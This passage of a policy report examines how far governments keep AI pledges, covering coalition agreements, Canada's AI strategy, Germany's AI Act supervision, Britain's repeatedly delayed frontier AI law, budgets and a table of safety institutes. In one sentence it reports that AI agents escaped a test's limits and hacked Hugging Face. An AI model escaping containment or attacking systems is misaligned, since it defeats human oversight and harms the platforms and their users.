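Evidence from outside Austria also supports the effect of coalition agreements. Moury (2010), in *Coalition agreement and party mandate*, studied six governments in Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands between 1989 and 2006. She identified 1,199 testable promises of action in their agreements and found that ministers had acted on 68 percent of them on average. The figure ranged from 58 percent under Romano Prodi in Italy to 80 percent under Guy Verhofstadt in Belgium.

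Moury's standard was lower than the Austrian one. She counted a promise as carried out once the government had presented a matching bill, even if parliament never passed it. She also left out governments that had to rewrite their program after an extraordinary event. The 68 percent therefore measures how often ministers follow instructions in fairly normal times, and it is too high as a base rate for new laws.

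Moury then traced 422 important cabinet decisions back to their origins. Sixty percent came from the coalition agreement, or 68 percent excluding decisions forced by unexpected events. The agreements had specified about a third of the decisions precisely, which left ministers some discretion over the rest. Verhofstadt's agreement was shorter than average, yet 81 percent of his government's decisions came from it, again excluding those forced by unexpected events. Moury takes this as a sign that ministers hold back on subjects the agreement does not mention.

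If she is right, a coalition agreement that doesn't mention AI safety is a reason to expect no new law on it, even if the parties promised one in their manifestos. One party leader told her that manifestos sometimes contain demands "that we know will never be enforced", and parties can drop these in coalition talks. But about one in eight of the decisions in her data were responses to something nobody had planned for. AI has produced plenty of surprises since 2023, so omitting AI safety from an agreement is probably weaker evidence against a new law than omitting most other subjects.

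Parliament can also hold ministers to a bargain, but only partly. Bäck and colleagues collected more than 2,000 important economic and social reforms that coalitions in nine Western European countries adopted between 1985 and 2005. Where parliaments had strong oversight powers, ministers' parties had less influence over the content of reforms, but those powers had little effect on ministers' ability to keep a reform off the agenda. Committees can rewrite a bill, but they rarely have the staff to write a complicated one from scratch.

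Who runs the ministry matters most when a promise requires a new and technical law, as most promises to regulate advanced AI do. A coalition partner can strengthen a weak AI bill in committee, but it can do much less if the minister never sends parliament a bill.

### A subject without a ministry

Responsibility for AI seldom sits with one ministry, although the discussion above assumes it does. A digital ministry may oversee the institute that tests models, while an industry ministry tries to attract the companies that build them. The interior ministry deals with cyberattacks and police use of AI, the defense ministry deals with weapons, and the finance ministry sets their budgets. Governments also move these responsibilities between ministries, and Britain has abolished the technology department that led on AI.

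In a coalition, responsibility for AI policy can be split between parties. When Germany's government took office in May 2025, the Christian Democrats held the digital and economy ministries; their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, held interior and research; and the Social Democrats held finance, justice and defense. A German party that makes a promise on AI will therefore often run only some of the relevant ministries.

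A forecaster can list the ministers who would have to act. Suppose a promise needs two of them, and each has an 80 percent chance of acting. If their decisions were independent, the chance that both act would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. But both answer to the same head of government, so their decisions tend to align, and the true figure lies between 64 and 80 percent. A promise that needs four ministers is usually less likely to be kept than one that needs only one.

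### Canada's AI minister

Canada tried to solve the problem by creating the post of minister for AI, which Prime Minister Mark Carney gave to Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, in May 2025. The case shows how much a dedicated minister can do when other ministers hold many of the relevant powers. It doesn't show how coalition partners treat each other's promises, because the Liberals govern alone.

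Other ministers held many of the files that touched on AI. In the spring of 2026, Global News reported that the culture minister, Marc Miller, was preparing the law on online harms, including rules for chatbots, and that the justice minister had a bill against sexual deepfakes. The Competition Bureau dealt with pricing by algorithm, and Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had the privacy law. "I just try not to answer for another minister," Solomon said. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it emerged that OpenAI had known about the killer's chatbot activity months earlier and had not told the police. Solomon summoned the company's executives to Ottawa, where they met him and three other ministers.

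Solomon's main task was to produce a new national AI strategy. He held a 30-day public consultation in October 2025 and later promised to publish the strategy in the first quarter of 2026. He missed that deadline, and Carney launched the strategy on June 4. Under the usual rule in pledge research, the government kept its promise to produce a strategy, but companies and research institutes that were waiting for it before making plans had to wait for months.

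Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) sets dates for many of its economic goals, such as 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and AI use in 60 percent of businesses by 2034, but not for its safety actions. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, called the document "light on timelines and details", and Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, made the same complaint about its plans to protect Canadians.

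Its main safety promises vary in how easily anyone could check them:

- **Money for testing.** The government will invest $50 million in the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track risks and evaluate models. Anyone can check this in the public accounts, but without a date the government can spread the money over many years.
- **Certification.** It will create a "Canada Trusted AI" label to help buyers identify trustworthy products. The label will either exist or not, though the strategy does not set out how strict it will be.
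- **New laws.** It will modernize consumer privacy law and introduce online safety laws.
- **Cooperation.** It will work on transparency, including watermarks for AI-generated content, and work with frontier AI companies and international partners against security threats. These promises are too broad to fail. The partnership on AI security that Canada renewed with Britain in October, announced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), is already enough to satisfy part of them.

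The promised online safety laws would cover AI chatbots, so they could bind companies such as OpenAI that also develop the most capable models. But in the strategy, the government promises no law or other binding rules on how these companies develop or test such models. An earlier Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022, would have regulated high-impact AI systems, but Parliament never passed it.

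The government moved fastest on legislation. It introduced a privacy bill and an online safety bill within about two weeks of the strategy, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026). The online safety bill, C-34 (the Safe Social Media Act), would ban children under 16 from social media. The government had promised in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) that the new online safety rules would also protect chatbot users.

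The government kept its promise on online safety in June if "introduce" means presenting a bill, but it has not yet done so if the word means bringing a law into force. The House of Commons began its main debate on the bill, C-34, on October 21, and the heritage committee still had it on December 5, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, a post on the blog MediaPolicy (2026). Moury would count the promise as carried out, but the Austrian researchers would not do so yet.

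In *Regulator First, Rules Later*, Geist (2026) counts about 50 key decisions that C-34, if passed, would leave to the cabinet and to a Digital Safety Commission that does not exist yet. The commission could fine companies up to $10 million or 3 percent of their global revenue, as BetaKit (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. It would also enforce privacy rules in the private sector. Solomon's privacy reform therefore relies on a body that Miller's bill has to create, so a delay to Miller's bill could hold up Solomon's reform.

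The AI minister did not lead the promise that has reached a parliamentary committee, so the case gives little support to the idea that a dedicated minister gets AI laws moving. Solomon may have helped in ways outsiders can't easily see, and the prime minister's backing probably mattered more than either minister's title. Solomon has since called for a global AI safety board, which no Canadian minister can deliver alone. On December 3 he told reporters that the world needed one very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

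### AI oversight in Germany's coalition agreement

Germany's 2025 coalition agreement is closer to the cases that Moury and the Austrian researchers studied. The Christian Democrats, the CSU and the Social Democrats promised to apply the European Union's AI Act in a way that favored innovation and kept bureaucracy low. They also agreed to set up a digital ministry and did so within weeks. Karsten Wildberger, a former retail executive, became its first minister.

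The promise about the AI Act is hard to code as written, because people will disagree about what counts as low bureaucracy. The part that can be tested is a national law naming the authorities that supervise AI systems, which the Act requires of every member state. Germany missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for naming them. In February 2026 the cabinet approved Wildberger's bill, which gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, the regulator of telecommunications and energy networks. By Moury's standard, that approval would be enough to count the promise as kept. Under the Austrian rule, the law also has to take effect before the parliamentary term ends in 2029.

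The Austrian model would give this promise about a 65 percent chance, since it was in the agreement and a minister from one of the parties behind it ran the lead ministry. That is almost certainly too low, because EU law requires Germany to name its supervisors whatever the coalition agreement contains and whichever parties govern. The agreement had more influence over how light the supervision would be, but coders can't easily check that part of the promise.

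## Britain's promised law on the most powerful AI models

Labour has run every British ministry since July 2024, so no coalition partner or rival party's minister could stop it from regulating advanced AI. Yet by early December 2026 it had not introduced the law it promised. Labour has until 2029 to keep the pledge, and one failure would not refute a base rate of 86 percent, which allows for about one failed pledge in seven. Because the usual obstacles are absent, this case makes it easier to see what else can delay a promise.

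### From the manifesto to missed dates

Labour's 2024 manifesto set no date for its "binding regulation" and did not say what AI companies would have to do. According to the newsletter Transformer, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had promised to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law and to make the leading developers release their safety data. Transformer expected the law to make voluntary promises from the Seoul summit legally binding, such as developers' promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

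The government restated the pledge in the King's Speech of July 17, 2024, in which the monarch reads out its plans for the coming session of Parliament. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), calls this a similar commitment to the manifesto's, but the wording is weaker because the government could always say it was still seeking a law. The government also left AI out of its list of bills for the session.

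In November 2024 Kyle said the law would come in 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had planned to publish a bill before Christmas but now did not expect one before the summer. They wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025 the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a larger bill that would also deal with copyright. He put aside a short, narrow bill that would have required companies to hand over their models to the institute for testing.

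Keir Starmer, then prime minister, replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall in September 2025. Ministers kept working on compulsory testing before release, and a new session of Parliament began in 2026, but no bill appeared. In a House of Lords debate on June 4, 2026, which the website Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, one peer said the government was passing a law on cybersecurity across all sectors but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" because Britain feared impeding growth.

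Parliament gave ministers one relevant power in this period. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, mainly to protect against harm from illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, ministers had not used this power by mid-October.

### A new prime minister and a new minister for AI

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on AI. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) reported on July 22 that peers were pressing the new government on what would happen to funding and strategy.

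Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI. He could attend cabinet and held posts in both the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department. He had already answered MPs' questions about AI as a minister on July 8, while Starmer was still prime minister, in a hearing that the Business and Trade Committee published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

Pressure for a law grew over the summer. In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether he still thought voluntary commitments from AI companies were enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). Ten days later, a committee of MPs and peers called for immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation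 of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), which described the law on AI as "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate the regulators.

The government rejected the boldest proposals. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays a BBC report that ministers had refused to create a legal power to switch off dangerous models in Britain. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Labour had not promised either measure, so the refusals did not break its pledge.

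Ministers were less definite about regulation in general. "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient," a spokesperson said, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In a letter of September 23 to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But the plans for compulsory testing had lapsed, as The Guardian had reported five days earlier. Soon afterwards, Narayan told Labour's conference that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

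### The cyber bill, the committee and the prime minister

On October 12 Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government announced changes to the law and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Muncaster, 2026).

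A week later the government tabled its new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith, the powers to inspect and test would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, which is to help the government understand how AI-related cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act of Parliament) and a consultation with industry would follow.

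Byrne's committee had meanwhile begun an inquiry. On October 13 it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee had promised to compare the protections in the cyber bill with this evidence when it announced the inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026).

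The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on November 18. It concluded that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and listed ten gaps. Four concern information. The government has no legal right to examine a model, nobody independent verifies companies' safety claims, and companies do not have to report incidents or supply safety evidence before release. Three concern control. Companies face too few limits on how they train and use models internally, no authority can halt a model's deployment, and safeguards are weak for irreversible releases. The committee also found no definition of acceptable risk, inadequate liability and redress, and too little protection for whistleblowers. Seven of its 11 members are Labour MPs, so the demand for a law comes partly from the governing party.

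On November 30, three days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools and read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (*Evidence from the Prime Minister*, Liaison Committee, 2026).

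Burnham proposed four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He wrote to the committee the same day in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he promised that his government would pass the cyber bill. When the committee asked about a dedicated AI bill, he said that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter reported that he acknowledged the cyber bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The government set no timetable for anything further.

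On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further than Burnham. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). In effect, he rejected the core of the bill Kyle had planned.

### The government's case for waiting

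Reynolds mainly worries that a law could leave Britain without the most advanced models. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Britain cannot order these companies to build differently, and if it sets conditions for selling in Britain, a company can delay a release there or skip the country. British businesses would then work with older tools, and British institutions would have to defend themselves against attackers with newer ones. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds was warning specifically against Britain regulating alone.

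Constantin relays a report in The Guardian that officials also fear a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American tools. The institute tests some models before release because companies choose to let it. A company may share an unreleased model with scientists who can only give advice, but hesitate if a regulator could use their findings to block the release.

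Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever companies develop it. Countries already do this with imported medicines and cars. His committee also argues that the access that ministers want to protect is insecure, since voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". A company could stop cooperating at any time without breaking the law.

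The main question is how likely companies are to leave, and Reynolds gave no estimate. That probably depends on what a law would require. Companies that already let the institute test their models would lose little if testing became a duty, and a duty to report incidents would not delay a release. A power to stop deployment could do them far more harm. The fear of losing access is therefore a better argument against such a power than against the narrow testing bill that ministers put aside in 2025. Burnham has said that some people in the AI companies told him "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). That is some evidence against a mass withdrawal, although people who want global rules may still dislike British ones.

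The government's argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a Chinese developer has published such a model, a British law on sales can do little to control it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that these models are difficult to control after release, and that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

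Narayan gave other reasons at the party conference, where he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centers to build it and because its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstates English law. A developer can train lawfully on licensed material, and one that copies without a license mainly risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, as Breese explains. The photo agency Getty Images, which sued Stability AI in London, dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. The copyright argument therefore does not apply to the companies Labour promised to regulate, which do most of their training abroad.

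In his October speech, Narayan made the better point that laws achieve little without people to enforce them. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories failed until the state appointed four inspectors in 1833. But Parliament created those inspectors by statute and gave them the power to enter factories. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no such power. Narayan's example therefore supports both building up the institute and passing the law his critics want.

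Burnham and the business committee both favour international agreement but disagree about the order. The committee wants new British laws alongside an international convention. Chatham House, a British research institute on foreign affairs, argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the international route needs the United States and China on board. If a British law has to wait for that, Labour's ability to keep its pledge depends on the American and Chinese governments.

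### Which explanations fit the dates

The long sequence of delays makes it possible to test the explanations, because a cause has to come before its effect.

The government abolished the technology department about a year and a half after ministers missed their first date, so the abolition cannot have caused the original delay, but it may have made a new bill harder to organize. The October announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), came from four bodies, including the Cabinet Office and the new digital and culture department. However, the reorganized government produced a clause on AI companies within three months, which suggests that it can write AI law when it wants to.

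Ministerial turnover is only a slightly better explanation. Kyle made the specific promises and was in charge during both delays reported in 2025. Narayan served under both prime ministers. The change of prime minister could help explain why the plan for compulsory testing lapsed in 2026, although ministers may have been losing interest in it before Starmer left.

A more plausible explanation for the period up to the summer of 2026 is that the law was a low priority. Coleman (2026), in *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy*, doubted that the new prime minister's constituents worried much about access to the latest American model. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, reported that Burnham had said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI. In his October speech, Narayan took credit for banning AI-made intimate images and announcing a social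 media ban for children under 16, both of which voters are likely to notice.

By the end of November, however, Burnham had set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chaired, and was describing AI as close to "a dangerous tipping point". He still did not promise a bill, and this can no longer be explained by AI being a low priority.

Concern about American companies and the American government is the explanation that best fits the delay. It was among the reported reasons in February 2025, under Starmer and Kyle. Reynolds gave a version of it 22 months later, after the prime minister, the department and the lead minister had all changed. Ministers may find it a convenient reason to give in public, and copyright, a domestic dispute, caused part of the delay in 2025, but no other explanation covers the whole period. Labour controls every position whose agreement a British law formally requires,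 but it has acted as if it also needed the agreement of companies abroad.

Because the pledge had no date and no list of duties, ministers could postpone the law repeatedly without ever having to say they had dropped it. A government that wanted to act could still have done so, and Kyle's promises show that Labour had specific measures in mind. More precise wording might have made delay more politically damaging, though probably not enough to outweigh the fear of losing access.

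### What forecasters could have seen in advance

Within two weeks of the election, Transformer passed on a Politico report that an AI bill was unlikely to be in the first King's Speech, and predicted that companies would lobby hard to weaken any regulation. It also cited a more hopeful Politico report that civil servants had started drafting the law. Both reports could be true, since officials can draft a bill that ministers never introduce. The King's Speech then mentioned legislation but did not list a bill, which was a good reason to lower the estimated chance of a law in the first session.

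The reasons for each delay were more useful for forecasting than the delays themselves. A bill that is late because lawyers are still drafting it will probably appear, but one that is late because ministers fear the American government's reaction will stay late until that fear fades, and nothing in early 2025 suggested that it would fade soon. Kyle's decision to add copyright was another bad sign, because it tied a short bill on a handful of companies to a much wider dispute.

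None of this justified dismissing the pledge. The 86 percent figure covers whole terms of office, so it is not the chance of a law within two years. A forecaster in July 2024 could reasonably have given a low probability for 2025 and a fairly high one for 2029.

In late 2026, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the institute's warning made some legislation more likely, but Reynolds ruled out the most obvious form of it. Waiting for an international agreement would also take up most of 2027, leaving less than two years before the next election is due. Khan's objection that "principles are not laws" is also useful for coding the pledge, since Burnham's four principles do not fulfill any part of it.

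### Whether the new clause would count

The clause in the cyber bill fulfills no part of the pledge until Parliament passes it. If the clause itself obliges AI companies to admit inspectors and submit to tests, companies would face a binding duty from the day it took effect, and "partially fulfilled" would be a fair grade. If it only lets ministers make rules imposing those obligations, the pledge should still count as unfulfilled until ministers make the rules. The plan for secondary legislation suggests that at least part of the clause works in this second way, and the unused power in the Crime and Policing Act shows that this government can hold such a power without using it.

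The clause cannot fully fulfill Labour's promise. Labour promised rules to ensure the "safe development and use" of the most powerful models, but the clause is part of a law about cybersecurity. Of the committee's ten gaps, it is most relevant to the lack of a right to examine models. Depending on the detailed rules, it could also help with independent verification and incident reporting. The published accounts of the clause do not cover liability, whistleblowers or the definition of acceptable risk. The committee published its list a month after the government tabled the clause and still counted all ten gaps as open.

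A forecaster can avoid most of the argument by splitting the question in two. The first is whether Parliament will pass the clause. That is likely, because the government has a large majority and has publicly promised to pass the bill. The second is whether, before the next election, any developer of frontier models will have a legal duty in Britain to let the government test its models. That is much less certain, and it is closer to what Labour promised in 2024.

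## Budgets, staff and the delivery of national AI strategies

While Labour postponed its law on the most powerful AI models, it kept paying for the institute that tests them. Governments often attach a sum of money to an AI promise. The sum is much better evidence that the promise is serious once a legislature has approved the money and someone has hired people with it, though observers tend to treat the sum alone as proof. Many governments publish too little about their AI strategies for outsiders to tell whether this has happened.

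### From an announced sum to a working program

The government announces a sum, the legislature appropriates it (gives legal permission to spend it), a department pays it out, and the program hires people. A promise can fail at any of these steps.

Announcements can make a budget look bigger than it is. In the 2025 Spending Review, which set British departments' budgets for several years, the AI Security Institute received £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later wrote in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that the money would "expand work on frontier model testing". But the budget tables in DSIT (2025) show £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The £240 million is the total for those four years,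 so the annual budget was due to fall by 9 percent even before inflation. According to a footnote, the money is meant to "maintain current operations".

The institute's prospects improved in October 2026, when the government announced the package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the package includes another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. If the government spreads the £120 million evenly over the three years to 2029/30, the institute's budget will rise from £60 million a year to £100 million.

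Getting spending approved is harder in the United States than in Britain, where a government with a majority can count on Parliament's approval. Congress often passes two kinds of law for one program. An authorization allows an agency to run the program and may name a sum, but the agency can't spend anything until Congress also passes an appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to write the American AI safety institute into law and authorize its funding. Even if the bill passes, the institute will depend on later votes for its money.

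Departments do not always spend what they planned. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide, because it intended to move money from programs that underspent or underperformed to others. Outsiders usually learn what a department spent from its annual accounts, long after the announcement.

Hiring may be the hardest step for AI programs. In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint study by 12 national audit offices, 11 of the 12 countries named a shortage of skilled people as a barrier to using AI in government, and eight named a shortage of money. Britain addressed the skills shortage by setting up a recruitment team for AI specialists, with staff from companies such as Google DeepMind, and the institute now has more than 100 technical staff. The new Biosecurity Lab still has to hire its staff, so the institute's £120 million will probably produce finished work sooner than the lab's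 £100 million.

After a government announces a sum, three steps remain. If each has an illustrative 90 percent chance of success, given that the one before succeeded, the chance of a working program is 0.9³, or 73 percent. A forecaster who learns that the legislature has approved the money can drop one of the three factors, which raises the estimate to 81 percent.

### Promises that cost money and promises that need rules

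Both expensive and inexpensive promises can fail. Expensive ones compete with every other demand on the budget, and a finance minister can cut them every year. A new rule costs the government little, but it imposes costs on companies, which have good reason to resist it.

Thomson and colleagues' comparison of 12 countries can't show which effect is stronger, because their model didn't measure what each pledge would cost. Their result on economic growth doesn't show this either, because growth may help governments keep both kinds of promise.

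Britain's record on AI does not fit the expectation. The government budgeted for the institute four years ahead but failed to introduce the law. This is a single case, but a plausible explanation is that testing AI models is cheap by the standards of public spending. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4 percent of the £58.5 billion that DSIT planned to spend on research and development over the same four years. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, was due to get five times as much as the institute.

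In a rich country, the cost of a safety institute is a poor reason to lower a forecast. Cost deserves more weight when a government promises computing infrastructure. The next British national supercomputer will cost £750 million, more than 12 times the institute's planned annual budget.

### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

In January 2025 the British government committed to 50 actions in its AI Opportunities Action Plan, most of them intended to help the country build and use AI. A year later it announced that it had met 38 of them, or 76 percent. That figure is a weak base rate for AI strategies.

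The government did the counting itself. DSIT, which was responsible for the plan, published the result, and the prime minister's data science team built the online dashboard that tracks the actions, as The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* explains. In pledge research, by contrast, the coders do not work for the government whose promises they judge.

DSIT also did not define "met" in its one-year report. Some of the achievements it described are results that anyone would recognize. Doctors were using AI on a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, and the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol was running. Others are first steps:

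- **Growth zones.** The government had designated five areas for new data centers. A designation does not build a data center, and DSIT listed moving "from designation to delivery" among the tasks ahead.
- **Training.** Companies had delivered one million AI courses toward a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. One worker can take several courses, so the number of people trained may be well below a million.
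- **Tutoring.** The government had announced trials of AI tutors in schools, but had yet to invite companies to bid for the work.

Long deadlines add to the problem. In its original response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the UK government promised to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. If officials mark an action like this as met in 2026, they can only mean that the plans and the money are in place. A pledge researcher would grade the promise as partially fulfilled at most.

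The trade association techUK, which represents British technology companies, welcomed the progress but made a similar point in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026). It saw the most progress in planning, designations, skills programs and new institutions. Work was still under way on many of the actions closest to practical results, such as taking pilot projects nationwide and settling uncertainty about regulation.

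#### Regulation lagged behind growth

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of the actions on regulation, and the news service MLex likewise saw the least progress in that part of the plan. The chapter on regulation, safety and assurance (independent checking of AI products) contains eight actions. If half means four of those eight, the government met 34 of the other 42, or 81 percent. With so few actions, the gap could be a coincidence. Eight actions drawn at random from the 50 would include at least four unmet ones about 8 percent of the time.

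The details make a coincidence less likely, because the government moved faster on actions that needed funding than on those that needed a rule change. It funded the institute, gave regulators £12.5 million through two funds to build skills and try new approaches, and set up an £11 million fund for assurance companies, although that fund had not yet opened for applications. A planned "AI Growth Lab", which would let companies try out products that current regulation hinders, had reached only a call for evidence. According to Lewis Silkin, work had not begun on changing copyright law to make it easier to train AI models on existing texts.

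These actions are mostly about loosening rules or making them easier to follow, so they are not the safety regulation Labour promised in its manifesto. None of the 50 actions was a law on frontier AI, so a forecaster can't use the 76 percent, or even the 50 percent, as a base rate for such a law. The plan does suggest that a government can find small sums for safety more quickly than it can change rules, even when the change would please the industry.

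### Weak monitoring and untraceable money in Europe

The British government published a count, but elsewhere in Europe it is often impossible to say how much of its AI strategy a government has carried out. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that researches economic policy, examined this in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The Coordinated Plan dates from 2018 and aims to raise public and private investment in AI to at least €20 billion a year by 2030.

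The OECD surveyed EU governments and interviewed officials in 2024. Nearly all member states had an AI strategy, but some monitored it with specific indicators while others relied on general measures of digital progress. Few had commissioned an outside evaluation or reported regularly to the public.

Fewer than half of the governments had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. The rest paid for AI out of wider digital programs or the budgets of individual ministries, and EU programs that support AI do not label that spending as AI spending. So nobody can say with much confidence how close Europe is to its €20 billion target, and a government could cut its AI work substantially without the cut appearing in any published budget.

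The EUROSAI study reached a similar result. EUROSAI is the association of Europe's national audit offices, and the participating offices worked from a common list of more than 92 questions between May 2024 and December 2025. Five of the 11 countries that answered the question about money had a defined AI budget. Most of the 12 participating countries are EU members, so the two studies partly cover the same governments and do not independently confirm each other.

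Five countries also broke their spending down by purpose. The largest shares often went to computing power. One country spent 49 percent on high-performance computing, and another classed 83 percent of its spending as indirect support for AI linked to high-performance computing. Where governments tracked spending on regulation and governance, it was among the smaller items. Every country had made some body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines on its use, which suggests that appointing an overseer is easier than writing the rules it will apply.

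Some of the funding is also temporary. About two-thirds of the governments that described other sources of funding named European and international programs, including the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which makes its last payments at the end of 2026. Projects that depend on that fund will need another source of money in 2027.

Both reviews deal mainly with governments' efforts to promote and use AI, so they contain little about testing the most capable models. Their main lesson for forecasters is to ask about things that can be checked, such as whether a named institute will publish accounts showing a certain sum, or employ a certain number of people by a certain date. "Will the government spend €100 million on AI?" is a bad question if nobody can trace the spending.

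Contracts are another measure of government spending on AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, puts European governments' AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 at about $3.7 billion. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion of this, including $454 million in 2024. A signed contract is firmer evidence than an announcement, but contracts leave out civil servants' salaries, which are probably a large part of what a testing institute costs.

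### Pakistan's stalled policy

Publishing a strategy is weaker evidence than any of this. Stanford HAI also counts national AI strategies and warns that its figures show "policy intent rather than actual progress".

Pakistan's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Policy in mid-2025 with six parts, one of them on secure and responsible AI. Six months later, the newspaper Dawn wrote in its editorial *Stalled rollout* (2026) that only the part on public awareness had visibly progressed, and that this was largely an upcoming event. The AI Council that was supposed to oversee the policy did not yet exist, partly because of concerns that its design was too bureaucratic. Provincial governments, which control much of education, farming and health care, had not responded meaningfully.

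More money would not have solved either problem. Without the council, no one was clearly responsible for carrying out the policy, and the federal government could not order the provinces to take part. This evidence comes from an editorial rather than an audit, six months is a short time, and the government may have caught up since. Still, soon after the cabinet's decision, a forecaster could have checked whether the lead body had a chair and staff, and whether the governments that had to cooperate had agreed to do so.

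### The AI safety institutes compared

AI safety institutes are easier to assess than whole strategies because each is a single body that either exists or does not. The table compares seven of them, with dashes marking missing information.

| Country | Promised | Opened | Money | Staff | Legal basis | New name or mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | November 2023 | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year; £120m more announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Set up inside a ministry, without a statute | "Safety" became "Security" in February 2025 |
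| United States | November 2023 | Early 2024 | Up to $10m in 2024 | – | Part of a standards agency; bill for a statute in committee in June 2026 | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | – | – | Housed in a government agency | – |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | C$50m over five years | – | Government decision | – |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | – | About 30 planned | Housed in a state research institute; the AI Basic Act provides for it | – |
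| India | January 2025 | – | – | – | Network of universities and other partners under a government program | – |
| Australia | November 2025 | By May 2026 | A$29.9m | – | Government decision | – |

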